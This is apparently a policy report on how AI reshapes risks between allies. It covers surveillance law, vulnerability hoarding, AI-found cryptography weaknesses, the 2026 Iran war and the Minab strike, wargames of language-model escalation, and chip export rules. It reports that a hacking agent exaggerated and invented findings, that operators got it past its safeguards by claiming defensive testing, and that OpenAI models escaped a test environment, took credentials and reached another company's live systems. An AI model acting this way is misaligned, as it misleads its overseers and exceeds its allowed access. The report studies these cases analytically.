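The CLOUD Act gets the most attention in Europe and Canada because it covers data that American companies store in other countries. Gupta cites a warning in a 2025 Canadian white paper that the physical location of data no longer guarantees sovereignty over it. The issue is sensitive enough that Secretary of State Marco Rubio has told American diplomats to defend US law on data access, according to EUalive's *Rubio tells diplomats to defend U.S. data access law*. But the CLOUD Act is mainly a tool for police and prosecutors. For allies worried about espionage, Section 702 is a greater concern because it lets the government target foreigners abroad without an individual warrant. Its definition of foreign intelligence includes information about the conduct of foreign affairs, which covers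 most of what a foreign ministry writes.

Both laws work through companies, so they give little access to data that no company can reach. A closed network, such as the one that runs NATO's Maven system, is much better protected than an ordinary cloud account. Encryption also helps if only the customer holds the keys, but it helps less with AI because a model normally needs readable text to answer a question. A ministry that kept its files encrypted for years may start pasting them into a hosted model, along with questions that reveal its plans. Some newer chips reduce this problem because they can process data in a sealed area that the cloud company cannot read.

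The main safeguards protect Americans. Section 702 forbids targeting them, and Congress has argued for years about searches that turn up their messages by accident. The surveillance promises in NSPM-11, the 2026 directive on national-security AI, are also about American citizens, as was the limit that Anthropic defended against the Pentagon. An executive order that President Biden signed in 2022 went further, requiring surveillance to be proportionate whatever a person's nationality and letting people in approved countries file complaints. This was a real gain for private French citizens, but it did much less for the French government, because the order listed understanding a foreign government's intentions among the legitimate reasons to spy.

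### Finding a flaw, and keeping it

An agency that cannot get data from a company may be able to break in, often by using a software flaw. In a typical case, a program copies each incoming message into a block of memory with room for 256 characters, without checking the message's length. A longer message overwrites the memory after the block, which may include the address of the next instructions to run. An attacker who puts the right characters there can take control of the program.

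A model searches for such flaws much as a human researcher does, but it can go through far more code. It finds a place where a check seems to be missing, writes a message of 300 characters, runs the program and examines any crash. Most attempts fail, but each uses few resources. When a crash looks promising, the model keeps adjusting the message until the program runs the attacker's instructions. It may have to combine several flaws, because modern systems have defences against the simplest attacks.

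Whoever first finds a software flaw can report it to the maker, who repairs it for everyone, or keep it secret and use it. The NSA has done both. In January 2020 it told Microsoft about a serious weakness in how Windows checks digital certificates, and Microsoft released a repair to users everywhere. But it had earlier kept another Windows flaw secret for years and built a hacking tool around it. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April 2017. A month later the WannaCry attack used it and disrupted about a third of the health trusts in England. Microsoft had released a repair in March, after a warning from the NSA, but many hospitals had not installed it. The hospitals share the blame, but British patients were harmed partly because an American agency had kept the flaw secret.

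A small calculation shows why an agency might keep a flaw that its allies would want repaired. If n hostile groups are looking and each has a chance r of finding the same flaw within a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is

q = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

With five groups and r = 5%, q is about 23%. Suppose A gains intelligence worth 10 points by keeping the flaw secret, and A and its ally B would each lose 30 points if a hostile group used it. A's expected loss is 6.8 points, less than its gain, so A keeps the flaw secret. The allies' combined expected loss is 13.6 points, more than A's gain, so together they would be better off if A reported it.

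If AI raises each group's chance to 20%, q rises to 67% and A's expected loss rises to about 20. A should then report the flaw even if it cares nothing for B. Hoarding flaws therefore becomes less attractive when everyone has the AI, but more attractive when only A has it, because A finds more flaws while its rivals remain unlikely to find the same ones.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

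For some weeks in 2026, one American company was close to that position. Woodward and Rogoyski write that Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a preview of its most advanced model, had on its own found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser. In April, Anthropic withheld the model from the public and shared it only through Project Glasswing. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research group Epoch AI found that the model's ability to exploit flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of the trend, but it was less clear how much better the model was at finding flaws in practice.

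The launch partners were American organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation. That made sense if the aim was to protect as many people as possible quickly, because much of the world runs on their software, and a fix to Linux protects servers in Portugal as well as in the United States. But someone still has to separately check the software that only Portugal uses, such as its tax system.

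Allies got access later and unevenly. The British government's AI Security Institute tested the model. By June about 200 foreign institutions had access, but that figure does not show which ministries were among them. That month's export order delayed the EU's access to the successor, Mythos 5. Anthropic first decided who could have access, then the Commerce Department did, and no alliance had a say in either decision.

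### What attackers can already do

In 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group used a coding agent to do 80 to 90% of the tactical work in a hacking campaign, the first publicly known case of largely autonomous hacking outside a laboratory. Anthropic, which made the agent, detected the campaign in September and disclosed it in November. The operators got the agent to do this work by describing it as defensive testing. The agent looked for weaknesses, broke in, collected passwords, moved through networks and sorted the stolen data. The campaign had about thirty targets in technology, finance, chemicals and government.

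Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and most of the tools were ordinary open-source ones. The agent exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, so people had to check its work. A spy agency that uses a model to summarise an ally's calls would have the same problem.

In tests that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber-defence agency, published in March 2026, the best public AI models got more than halfway through a simulated attack, at about £65 an attempt, but none finished it. They did badly at reverse engineering (working out how a program works without its source code) and at managing several processes at once, and their activity was fairly easy for defenders to notice.

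Those limits did not last long. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in the British and American tests in July, the strongest closed models completed all 32 steps in six or seven out of ten attempts, though with their outer safeguards turned off. A human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the same steps. In December the NCSC published an article titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

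The shortage of skilled hackers used to give allies some protection, since an agency with only a few good teams will probably target its enemies first. With AI agents that cost £65 per hacking attempt, it could afford to target its allies too. No public evidence shows that the United States has used AI agents to hack an ally. If it did, the ally might struggle to prove it, because criminals and foreign agencies can rent the same models.

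An intrusion by an ally's AI might also be an accident. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a test environment it believed was isolated. The models obtained credentials, found a previously unknown flaw and reached the live systems of another company, Hugging Face. A bank in an allied country that found an American AI agent in its network would have to consider a failed experiment as a possible explanation, along with theft and espionage.

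### The cryptography findings of December 2026

A flaw in the mathematics of encryption can affect thousands of products at once, whereas a software flaw affects one product and the maker can usually repair it in weeks. Much of today's encryption relies on calculations that are easy in one direction and very hard in reverse. For example, a computer can multiply two enormous prime numbers in an instant, but no known method recovers them from the product in a reasonable time. Anyone who finds a much faster method could read data whose encryption relied on that difficulty.

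In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each found weaknesses of this general kind while testing unreleased models. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that private talks between the administration and the companies began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials that progress was much faster than expected. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

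The public learned of this on 2 December, when the NSA and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in current use. The agencies said the discoveries did "not present an immediate and widespread threat". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA also told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. These newer methods use different mathematics and are meant to withstand quantum computers.

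In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that the weaknesses did not affect the new American post-quantum standards. They said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and restricted access to the findings. They would not publish their methods and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. Both companies plan to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than intended.

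Accounts differ on whether the NSA tried to stop the research. The New York Times reported that the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause and to leave any further work to a small team coordinating with it (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei also reports a request to pause, and says it is unclear whether every company agreed. The NSA disputed these reports on 8 December (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The companies' joint statement does not mention a pause.

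### Which allies knew

On 3 December Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, said that the agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse called the discovery new and valid but would not name the algorithms, and referred to the NSA any questions about who had made it, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. Whitehouse did not say when Britain had heard, which could have been in the summer or the week before.

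There is weaker evidence that Washington privately warned other members of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* that Australian agencies joined the call for a faster transition. Canada published its own notice on 5 December. Both countries could easily have done this after reading the American announcement, so neither action proves that they had a private warning.

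EU governments seem to have known less. Politico reported that they worried about not getting full information from the United States. Their officials had to assess the risk and reassure the public without much reliable information, according to *Европа опасается новых угроз кибербезопасности из-за недостатка информации из США* (2026), a summary on the Azerbaijani news site Зеркало.az. *The US encryption push unnerves Europe’s cybersecurity apparatus* (Clark and Roussi, 2026) describes a fear of having to treat American intelligence agencies as the final judges of European security.

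On 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two of the new post-quantum standards. When the NSA issued its warning two days later without details, outsiders could not tell whether the warning was connected to that attack. If it was, the advice to adopt the new standards might be wrong. Britain had classified information, so Whitehouse could say the next day that the two were separate, but governments without that information had to take someone else's word for it.

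### The cost of learning late

Late warnings matter because spies can store encrypted messages now and read them years later. The NSA says adversaries are already doing so, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI speeds up Europe’s post-quantum encryption race* (2026). The cryptographer Michele Mosca has a simple rule for the danger. Let x be the number of years for which a message must stay secret, y the years until a government finishes replacing its encryption, and z the years until an attacker can break the old kind. Some messages are exposed if

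x + y > z

and the difference, x + y − z, is the number of years' worth of messages at risk. Suppose that diplomatic cables must stay secret for 10 years, that the replacement takes 4, which is roughly Britain's timetable for its most important systems, and that an attacker needs 8. Then six years of cables are at risk. If an ally starts half a year late because nobody warned it, the figure is six and a half. A government that finished within six months, as Anthropic and OpenAI hope to, would expose only two and a half.

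AI may reduce z, but nobody outside a few companies and agencies can say by how much. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the new discovery and thought that it would remain "the domain of national security". If that is right, bank customers have less to worry about than allied governments, because the United States, with its huge data centres and the NSA, is one of the states most likely to be able to use the discovery. No public evidence suggests that it has done so.

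But allies have read each other's encrypted messages before. In 2020 *The Washington Post* and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought the Swiss company Crypto AG in 1970. The two agencies used the company to sell rigged encryption machines to more than 100 countries, including NATO members such as Italy, Spain and Turkey, and read their messages.

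### The argument over slowing research

On 4 December, Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on cryptography, argued against a slowdown, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*. Goldwasser wants careful disclosure but thinks slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries, because nobody can assume those discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Cryptographers trust a method only after many people have tried and failed to break it, so fewer attempts by friendly researchers would leave less reason to trust it. Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, adds that limits on finding weaknesses could leave American consumers, businesses and the government more exposed.

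In July 2026 Anthropic reported that one of its models had helped find a weakness in HAWK, an experimental method for digital signatures. HAWK's designers then withdrew it from an American standards competition, before governments and companies relied on it. Because Anthropic published the result, Europeans learned of it when Americans did.

The best argument for a pause is the risk of theft. VandeHei reports that American intelligence officials fear China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. A pause would give defenders time to replace the old encryption if rivals are years behind and could catch up only by stealing, but it would mostly delay the defenders if rivals are months behind. Goldwasser's assumption looks safer because AI companies have quickly matched each other's results, and two of them found weaknesses separately in this case.

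For allies, the reported plan to leave the work to a small team coordinating with the NSA would be worse than either open research or a complete stop, because the NSA would keep learning about weaknesses while its partners learned only what it chose to share. Britain's spy chief has urged AI developers to open their laboratories to testing, according to Associated Press' *British Spy Chief Warns of AI’s ‘Catastrophic Risks’ and Cyber Disruption Ahead* (2026). If that included testing by allied governments, they would have a source of knowledge other than the NSA.

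### Warnings between partners

Allies also benefit from each other's surveillance, which is a good reply to much of this concern. Intelligence partners regularly warn each other of threats, and an agency that collects more can give more warnings. In 2007 German police arrested Islamist militants who were preparing car bombs, after American intelligence had intercepted their messages and alerted Germany. Better tools for sorting intercepted data should produce more such tips. The NSA also told Britain about the encryption weaknesses and publicly warned everyone else within months, whereas an agency that only wanted to exploit them would have kept them secret.

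Allies could also act on the public warning without knowing the secret behind it. The new standards are free for anyone to use, and Whitehouse said that they already protected about 70% of British internet traffic. Europeans don't have to rely on the NSA's assurances about the standards' quality, because American officials chose them in an open competition and researchers at European institutions did much of the work on the main standard for exchanging keys.

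This reply is strongest where help is hard to withhold. Once Microsoft repairs Windows, its allied customers get the repair even if Washington is unhappy with their governments. But the sender of a private warning decides who gets it, when, and in how much detail. Close partners did better than others in December, and a government that wasn't a close partner could do little about that except keep its systems up to date.

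An agency that warns a partner about threats can still read its cables, so warnings also don't replace restraint in spying. After the 2013 revelations about US surveillance, Germany asked the United States for an agreement not to spy on each other, but didn't get one.

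## How an ally can be drawn into an AI-assisted war

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and Iran struck back at targets across the region. Within days a UN fact-finding mission condemned both the attack and the retaliation as contrary to the UN Charter, Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters. Gupta describes the war as the first in which the US military used frontier AI on such a scale.

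Most of America's partners had no say in starting the war, but many had American bases on their soil, officers serving with American forces, intelligence in American databases, or American data centres near their cities. Any of these could draw them into it.

### Bases, officers and intelligence

In January the United Arab Emirates announced that it would not let anyone attack Iran from its territory, airspace or waters, but Iran still attacked it. The UAE hosts American forces, and a government under bombardment has little means of checking that a nearby base is taking no part in the attack.

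Britain stayed out of the first strikes. On 1 March, Prime Minister Keir Starmer accepted an American request to use British bases for the limited defensive purpose of destroying Iranian missiles in their depots and launchers. That night a drone hit the British air base at Akrotiri in Cyprus. Starmer later told Parliament that the drone had been launched before he announced the decision. Spain refused to let American forces use the bases at Rota and Morón for the war, and Trump threatened to cut off trade with Spain.

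So refusing did not protect the Emirates from Iran, or Spain from threats by its own ally. Both cases fit Snyder's dilemma almost unchanged, and AI had little to do with them. Refusing also seldom stops the war. In 1986 France and Spain closed their airspace to an American raid on Libya, and the bombers from Britain flew around them.

Officers on exchange can draw their government into an ally's war even if it has made no decision about the use of its bases. In March Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that three Australians had been aboard the American submarine that sank an Iranian frigate off Sri Lanka, and said that none of them took part in offensive action. A government can order its officers to step back from a mission, but stepping back is harder to define in a headquarters that runs on shared software, where an officer who corrects a map of air defences may contribute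 to a strike days later.

Shared intelligence raises the same difficulty. In November 2025 CNN reported that Britain had stopped giving the United States information about suspected drug boats in the Caribbean because it did not want to be complicit in strikes it considered illegal. Secretary of State Rubio denied the story. If the report is right, Britain could withdraw its help because the information had one narrow use and went stale within hours. An ally that has handed over ten years of satellite images to train a model can stop sending new ones, but the model will still recognise what it learned from the old ones until somebody retrains it.

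### Data centres as targets

On 1 March Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services facilities in Bahrain and the Emirates. According to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), Amazon confirmed structural damage and power cuts, and said its fire-suppression systems had also caused water damage. Iranian state media claimed the Revolutionary Guards had chosen the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations. Gupta calls the attacks the first publicly confirmed military strikes on commercial AI infrastructure.

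Later that month Iran named 18 technology companies as legitimate targets, among them Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Palantir and Oracle, on the grounds that they contributed effectively to military action against it. That wording comes from the legal test for a military objective, in Article 52 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977). An object such as a building or a bridge is a lawful target only if it meets two conditions:

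- by its nature, location, purpose or use, it makes an effective contribution to military action;
- destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

Neither Iran nor the United States has ratified the protocol, but most states accept this definition as customary law. If a target meets it, the attacker must still take precautions, and must call off the attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage.

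A data centre that serves banks and hospitals is a civilian object. It can become a military objective if an army also uses it to process targeting data and if destroying it would give the attacker a definite military advantage. The second condition is harder to meet, because a cloud company may be able to move the army's work to another country in minutes, and destroying the building would then gain the attacker very little. Outsiders cannot tell what the data centre in Bahrain was being used for, so they can't say whether Iran's claim about it was true.

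Gupta thinks the designation of the companies is legally arguable. That seems doubtful for the list as a whole, because the legal test applies to objects, not companies. A server that runs Palantir's targeting software for the US military could well qualify as a lawful target, but an Oracle sales office in Dubai would not, and its staff are civilians. Host governments still have to plan for what Iran will attack, whether or not the attack is lawful. By May, Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Oracle had all agreed to deploy AI on the Pentagon's classified networks, which probably gave Iran more reason to target them.

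The Gulf is likely to have many more such targets. In May 2025 Trump announced agreements to build frontier AI data centres in the Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Before the war many in Washington thought this was a good deal, and CNAS (2025), a defence think tank, recommended continuing the partnership, with safeguards to preserve the American lead in computing. Brookings, writing after the strikes, accepts building abroad but wants the US government to decide which kinds of work can go where. The risks it lists are theft of chips or model weights, the host's legal power over the site, the host's leverage because moving would be so expensive, and physical attack. Air defences and reinforced buildings cost a lot and may not stop a long campaign by cheap drones.

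Brookings also sees a risk that the United States will be the one entrapped. If American companies concentrate slow-to-replace training clusters in one foreign region, Washington may have to take on new commitments to defend them, much as it worries about the chip factories in Taiwan. A Gulf government may want those commitments. In the model at the start of this report, hosting the cluster could raise c, the share of the ally's strength that the host can count on, and also give the host's rival a new reason to attack.

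Whether hosting a data centre brings a country more protection or more danger may depend on what the centre does. Inference works better close to its users, while companies can train models almost anywhere. Losing a training cluster would hurt the United States more, so a training cluster probably attracts more protection. An inference centre is easier to replace, but during a war it may be running the software that picks targets, which makes it the more plausible military objective. A host that accepts only inference could therefore face more drone attacks with less protection.

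### The strike on Minab

On the first day of the war, an American strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The UN mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children. A separate UN communication in July cited information that at least 168 people had died, and Iranian state media reported at least 175.

The UN mission has published the fullest official findings so far. According to Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, the mission concluded in September that two American cruise missiles had hit the school, and that the United States had aimed at the school building rather than hitting it by accident while attacking the military site next door. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, which is a lower standard than a criminal court requires for a conviction. The finding also leaves open the possibility that the United States did not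 know the building was a school. Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the same mission accused Tehran of crimes against humanity.

The Pentagon has investigated too, but by late November it had published nothing, and its inquiry is known only through leaks. Two officials told The Intercept in March that investigators had preliminarily found the United States responsible (*Pentagon Report*, 2026). Sources told CBS News that the school was not the intended target and that outdated intelligence might explain the error (*Iran says a girls' school was hit by a deadly air strike*). Members of Congress demanded the findings in July and again in October, and Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to withhold them until after the midterm elections.

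Everything else about the cause rests on anonymous sources, who agree on much of it. The building had once been part of the neighbouring base, and the target records still showed it as military. One person told The Washington Post (2026) that the records listed it as a factory and an approved target. A letter to the Secretary of War, published by Senator Kaine's office, cites reporting that an analyst had questioned the label as early as 2019 and that officials kept revalidating the site anyway. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites CNN's sources, who said that the Pentagon's target-development software displayed alerts about old intelligence and that senior officers ignored them for "expediency".

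*Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation that describes Maven's role. People involved in the internal review said that Maven took in the outdated label and recommended the site as a target for the first day. Some staff at US Central Command trusted such recommendations too much. The specialists who normally assess the danger to civilians did not look at the site, partly because of staff cuts. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) had already described how, in 2025, the administration ended the Pentagon's programme for reducing civilian harm.

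| Reported cause | Reported by | Does it need AI? |
|---|---|---|
| The record of the site was years out of date | Several outlets' sources | No |
| Officers ignored alerts about old intelligence | CNN's sources | No, though the alerts came from software |
| Specialists on civilian harm did not assess the site | Bloomberg's sources | No |
| Staff trusted Maven's recommendation too much | Bloomberg's sources | Yes |

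Claude's part is less clear. Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using it only the day before the war began. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that investigators were examining whether any AI model was to blame, and that Claude was used with Maven to identify points of interest but did not create targets. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The retired general David Petraeus believes a person made the final decision, which is plausible and compatible with every row of the table.

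Maven's main contribution was probably speed. It helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). American planners had about 150 separate targets for the first day of the 1991 Gulf War. Better weapons explain some of the difference, and staff had prepared many of the Iranian targets long before the war, so the 86-second figure doesn't measure how long anyone spent on each target. But Bloomberg's sources said that Maven cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. That left less time for someone to check a recent photograph, where they might have seen a playground.

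They might also have missed it. The wrong label went uncorrected through at least seven years of slower, human work, despite the analyst's objection. On the present evidence, people made the original error and Maven quickly passed it on to officers who had fewer colleagues to check it. The Pentagon's report could change that conclusion, if it is published.

The press accounts blame American records and do not suggest that an ally supplied the label. But an ally that receives American target data also receives any errors in it.

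### Responsibility for a partner's strikes

Whether a state is legally responsible for helping an ally wage war depends mostly on Article 16 of the articles on state responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but the International Court of Justice treated Article 16 as customary law in 2007. Under Article 16, a state that helps another commit an unlawful act is responsible for helping if it knows the circumstances that make the act unlawful, and if the act would also be unlawful for the helper to commit. The commission's commentary adds that the helper must intend to facilitate the act and the help must contribute significantly to it.

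Knowledge is easy to establish for the war as a whole, because a government that lends a runway to bombers knows roughly where they are going. Under a 1974 UN resolution, lending territory for an act of aggression is itself an act of aggression. This helps explain why Starmer described the British permission as defensive. The UN Charter allows states to defend each other, so Britain could argue that it was protecting Gulf countries from Iranian missiles, even if the attack that started the war was unlawful.

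It is much harder to show that an ally knew about a single strike. If B gives A satellite images for A's targeting software, B may be unable to trace them to any one strike, as with the shared target list. B also will not know how long an officer looked at the target.

Numbers make the problem stranger. If 0.5% of A's records are wrong and it strikes 1,000 targets, it will hit about five wrong buildings on average, and the chance that it hits at least one is

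1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

B can therefore be almost certain that its ally will hit something by mistake, yet not know of any particular mistake. Most lawyers would say that this is not enough for responsibility under Article 16. A mistaken strike is also not automatically unlawful, because the breach lies in failing to do what is feasible to verify the target. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the United States failed that test at Minab by relying on outdated intelligence. To share responsibility, an ally would have had to know about those failures in advance.

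Article 16 gives B an incentive not to ask about A's targeting, because B's responsibility depends on what it knows. Some lawyers argue that deliberately avoiding the truth should count as knowing it, but no international court has settled the point. Ignorance also becomes harder to claim over time, since an ally that sent data to the same targeting system next year would already have read about the ignored alerts.

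National courts may require more of governments than Article 16 does. In July 2025 Germany's Constitutional Court ruled on a complaint by two Yemenis whose relatives had died in an American drone strike. They wanted Germany to act against the use of the American air base at Ramstein, which relays data for drone operations. The court rejected the complaint but accepted that Germany can have a duty to protect people abroad if there is a sufficient link to Germany and a serious danger that an ally is systematically violating international law. Software errors may be easier to recognize as systematic than human errors, which tend to look like separate accidents. A program that treats every old record the same way leaves a pattern, which people outside the ally's forces could find if they had access to the logs.

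### Language models as national leaders

Maven and Claude helped with targets in Iran, and nobody claims that they made the decision to go to war. But planning staffs also use language models to compare options, and leaders who get more aggressive advice may start or widen more wars, with consequences for their allies. Researchers have tried to measure how aggressive the models' advice is by having them play governments in a crisis.

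In an early experiment, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of the same model run eight fictional countries. All five models they tested, now long obsolete, tended to escalate, and a few games ended in nuclear strikes. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with human national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, according to the summary in Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026).

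Payne, who teaches at King's College London, used newer models and a longer game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a secret action, which did not have to match. The actions came from a list of 30, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time. Occasionally, the program replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one to simulate an accident, and informed only the side whose action it had changed.

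The models used nuclear weapons readily. The figures are shares of each model's games:

| Model | Nuclear signals or threats | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic nuclear attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The accident rule caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars after the model had chosen a slightly less extreme action, while Gemini chose its one all-out war deliberately. No model picked any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing badly. Opponents backed down only 25% of the time after nuclear threats and strikes.

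GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most with the circumstances. In games without a deadline, it was cautious and lost all four it played against other models. In games with a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons every time and won six out of eight. A defence ministry that had tested it only without a deadline would have thought it safe.

One scenario tested an alliance by warning that backing down might lead other partners to defect. Claude and Gemini reached the threat of strategic nuclear attack within 16 turns. In the same scenario, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, although one side was slowly losing territory. No player in any of these games represented the ally whose loyalty was at stake, so it could not refuse a base, plead for talks or threaten to leave, as weaker allies do in real crises. Payne lists games with several parties and alliances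 as future work.

There are other reasons not to read the table as a forecast. The rules gave territory to whichever side escalated further, so some of the aggression may reflect the game rather than the models, though the two patient copies of GPT-5.2 show that the rules did not force it. The instructions described one leader as unpredictable and fond of risk, and told some players that their opportunity might not come again. The deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate their effect from that of the other scenario details. The samples are also small. Six wins in eight games is compatible with a true win rate between about 35% and 97%. All three models are now well behind the best ones. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) has since tested frontier models on proliferation and arms control as well as escalation.

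Above all, a real president has advisers, voters and children, and can ignore the model, so the games cannot show how often a leader would follow such advice. They can still show that a model's restraint in one setting is weak evidence of how it will behave in another. Crises usually come with deadlines, so this is useful for an ally to know before it accepts an assurance that its partner's planning software has passed a safety test.

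### The alliance's share and AI's share

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, study how smaller wars grow into wars between great powers. They argue that in alliances and proxy wars, AI adds to existing pressures to escalate rather than creating new routes to escalation. They also argue that it weakens what used to contain escalation, such as having hours to decide and enough deniability for a patron to hold back. They judge it only "somewhat likely" that proxy wars and alliance entrapment will increase the danger, and note that AI could also help governments manage crises. They assess the direction of the change but not its size.

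They express the danger as a product of several chances, and a similar product works for a single ally. Let w be the chance that A fights a war in B's region within ten years, i the chance that the enemy then attacks B over it, and d the chance that B gets out or fends off the attack before suffering serious harm. The chance that B suffers serious harm in A's war is

w · i · (1 − d)

With invented values of w = 20%, i = 50% and d = 40%, this is 6%. If AI makes A a little readier to fight (w = 24%), gives the enemy data centres to aim at (i = 60%) and shortens the time for diplomacy (d = 30%), the result is about 10%. Together, these modest changes raise the danger by two thirds.

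If there were no bases, shared headquarters or data centres, and i were 5% without AI and 6% with it, B's risk would be 0.6% without AI and 1% with it. In this example, the close military relationship multiplies the risk by ten and AI by less than two. AI could even lower the risk. With the bases and other facilities in place, if better air defences raised d to 65% while w and i stayed at their higher values, B's risk would be about 5%, slightly less than before AI.

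The war on Iran fits this pattern fairly well. Iran attacked countries that hosted American forces, as it could have done in 1996, and Britain and Spain argued with the United States about runways. The data centres are the clearest exception. A country usually gets a foreign base through a treaty, after a debate about the risks, whereas it gets a data centre through a planning application, a power contract and some tax relief. A government that has refused to host American troops may therefore still have a data centre on its territory that an enemy of the United States wants to destroy.

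## How one ally's AI trade can strengthen another's adversary

A country can face a stronger enemy because of what its ally's companies sell, even if it stays out of the ally's wars. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union machine tools and controllers for shaping ship propellers. Better propellers made Soviet submarines quieter, and the job of finding them fell mainly to the United States. Soviet designers were already working on the noise problem, so nobody knows how much the sale contributed, but Congress punished both companies.

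AI gives a rival more ways to gain from an ally's civilian industry than machine tools did, and several involve no shipment.

| Channel | What reaches the rival | What the rival must still supply | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | Computing power | Electricity, data centres, engineers, models | Export licences |
| Chipmaking equipment | The means to make its own chips | Years of factory experience, other tools and materials | Dutch, Japanese and US licences |
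| Cloud rental | Use of chips in another country | Its own data and models | US rule of November 2026 |
| Open-weight models | A finished model | Chips to run it, military data | The developer's choice to release |
| Distillation | Some of a stronger model's skill | A decent model to start from, chips | Blocked accounts, hidden reasoning |
| Research | Methods and trained people | Money and computing | Visa and funding checks |
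| Theft | Designs, or a complete model | Chips, and people who understand the designs | Company security |

Whichever of these channels a rival uses, its own armed forces still have to connect the model to a radar and teach officers to use it. The Pentagon's experience suggests that this is slow.

### Chips

The United States has required licences to sell its best AI chips to China since October 2022, and has changed how strict the rules are several times. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, which Nvidia had designed to stay within the earlier limits. It allowed them again three months later, as Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* recounts. In December 2025 Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the stronger H200 if the US government received 25% of the proceeds, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US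 export policy* (2026).

Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains that since 15 January 2026 the Commerce Department has reviewed applications to export certain advanced chips to China case by case, instead of presuming refusal. The conditions in the Federal Register cap shipments of each chip to China at half the amount shipped to American customers. Buyers must screen out unauthorised remote users, and existing bans on military users still apply.

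The ban on military users is the weakest of these conditions. A civilian company can train a model on the chips and publish it, and the army can then download the model without owning an American chip.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its third quarter but has now stopped shipping them, according to *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Deccan Chronicle. If Washington took its 25% share of all those sales, it earned about $600 million.

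Smuggled chips reach China too. In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". But on 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled", as ChinaTechNews.com's *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) reports.

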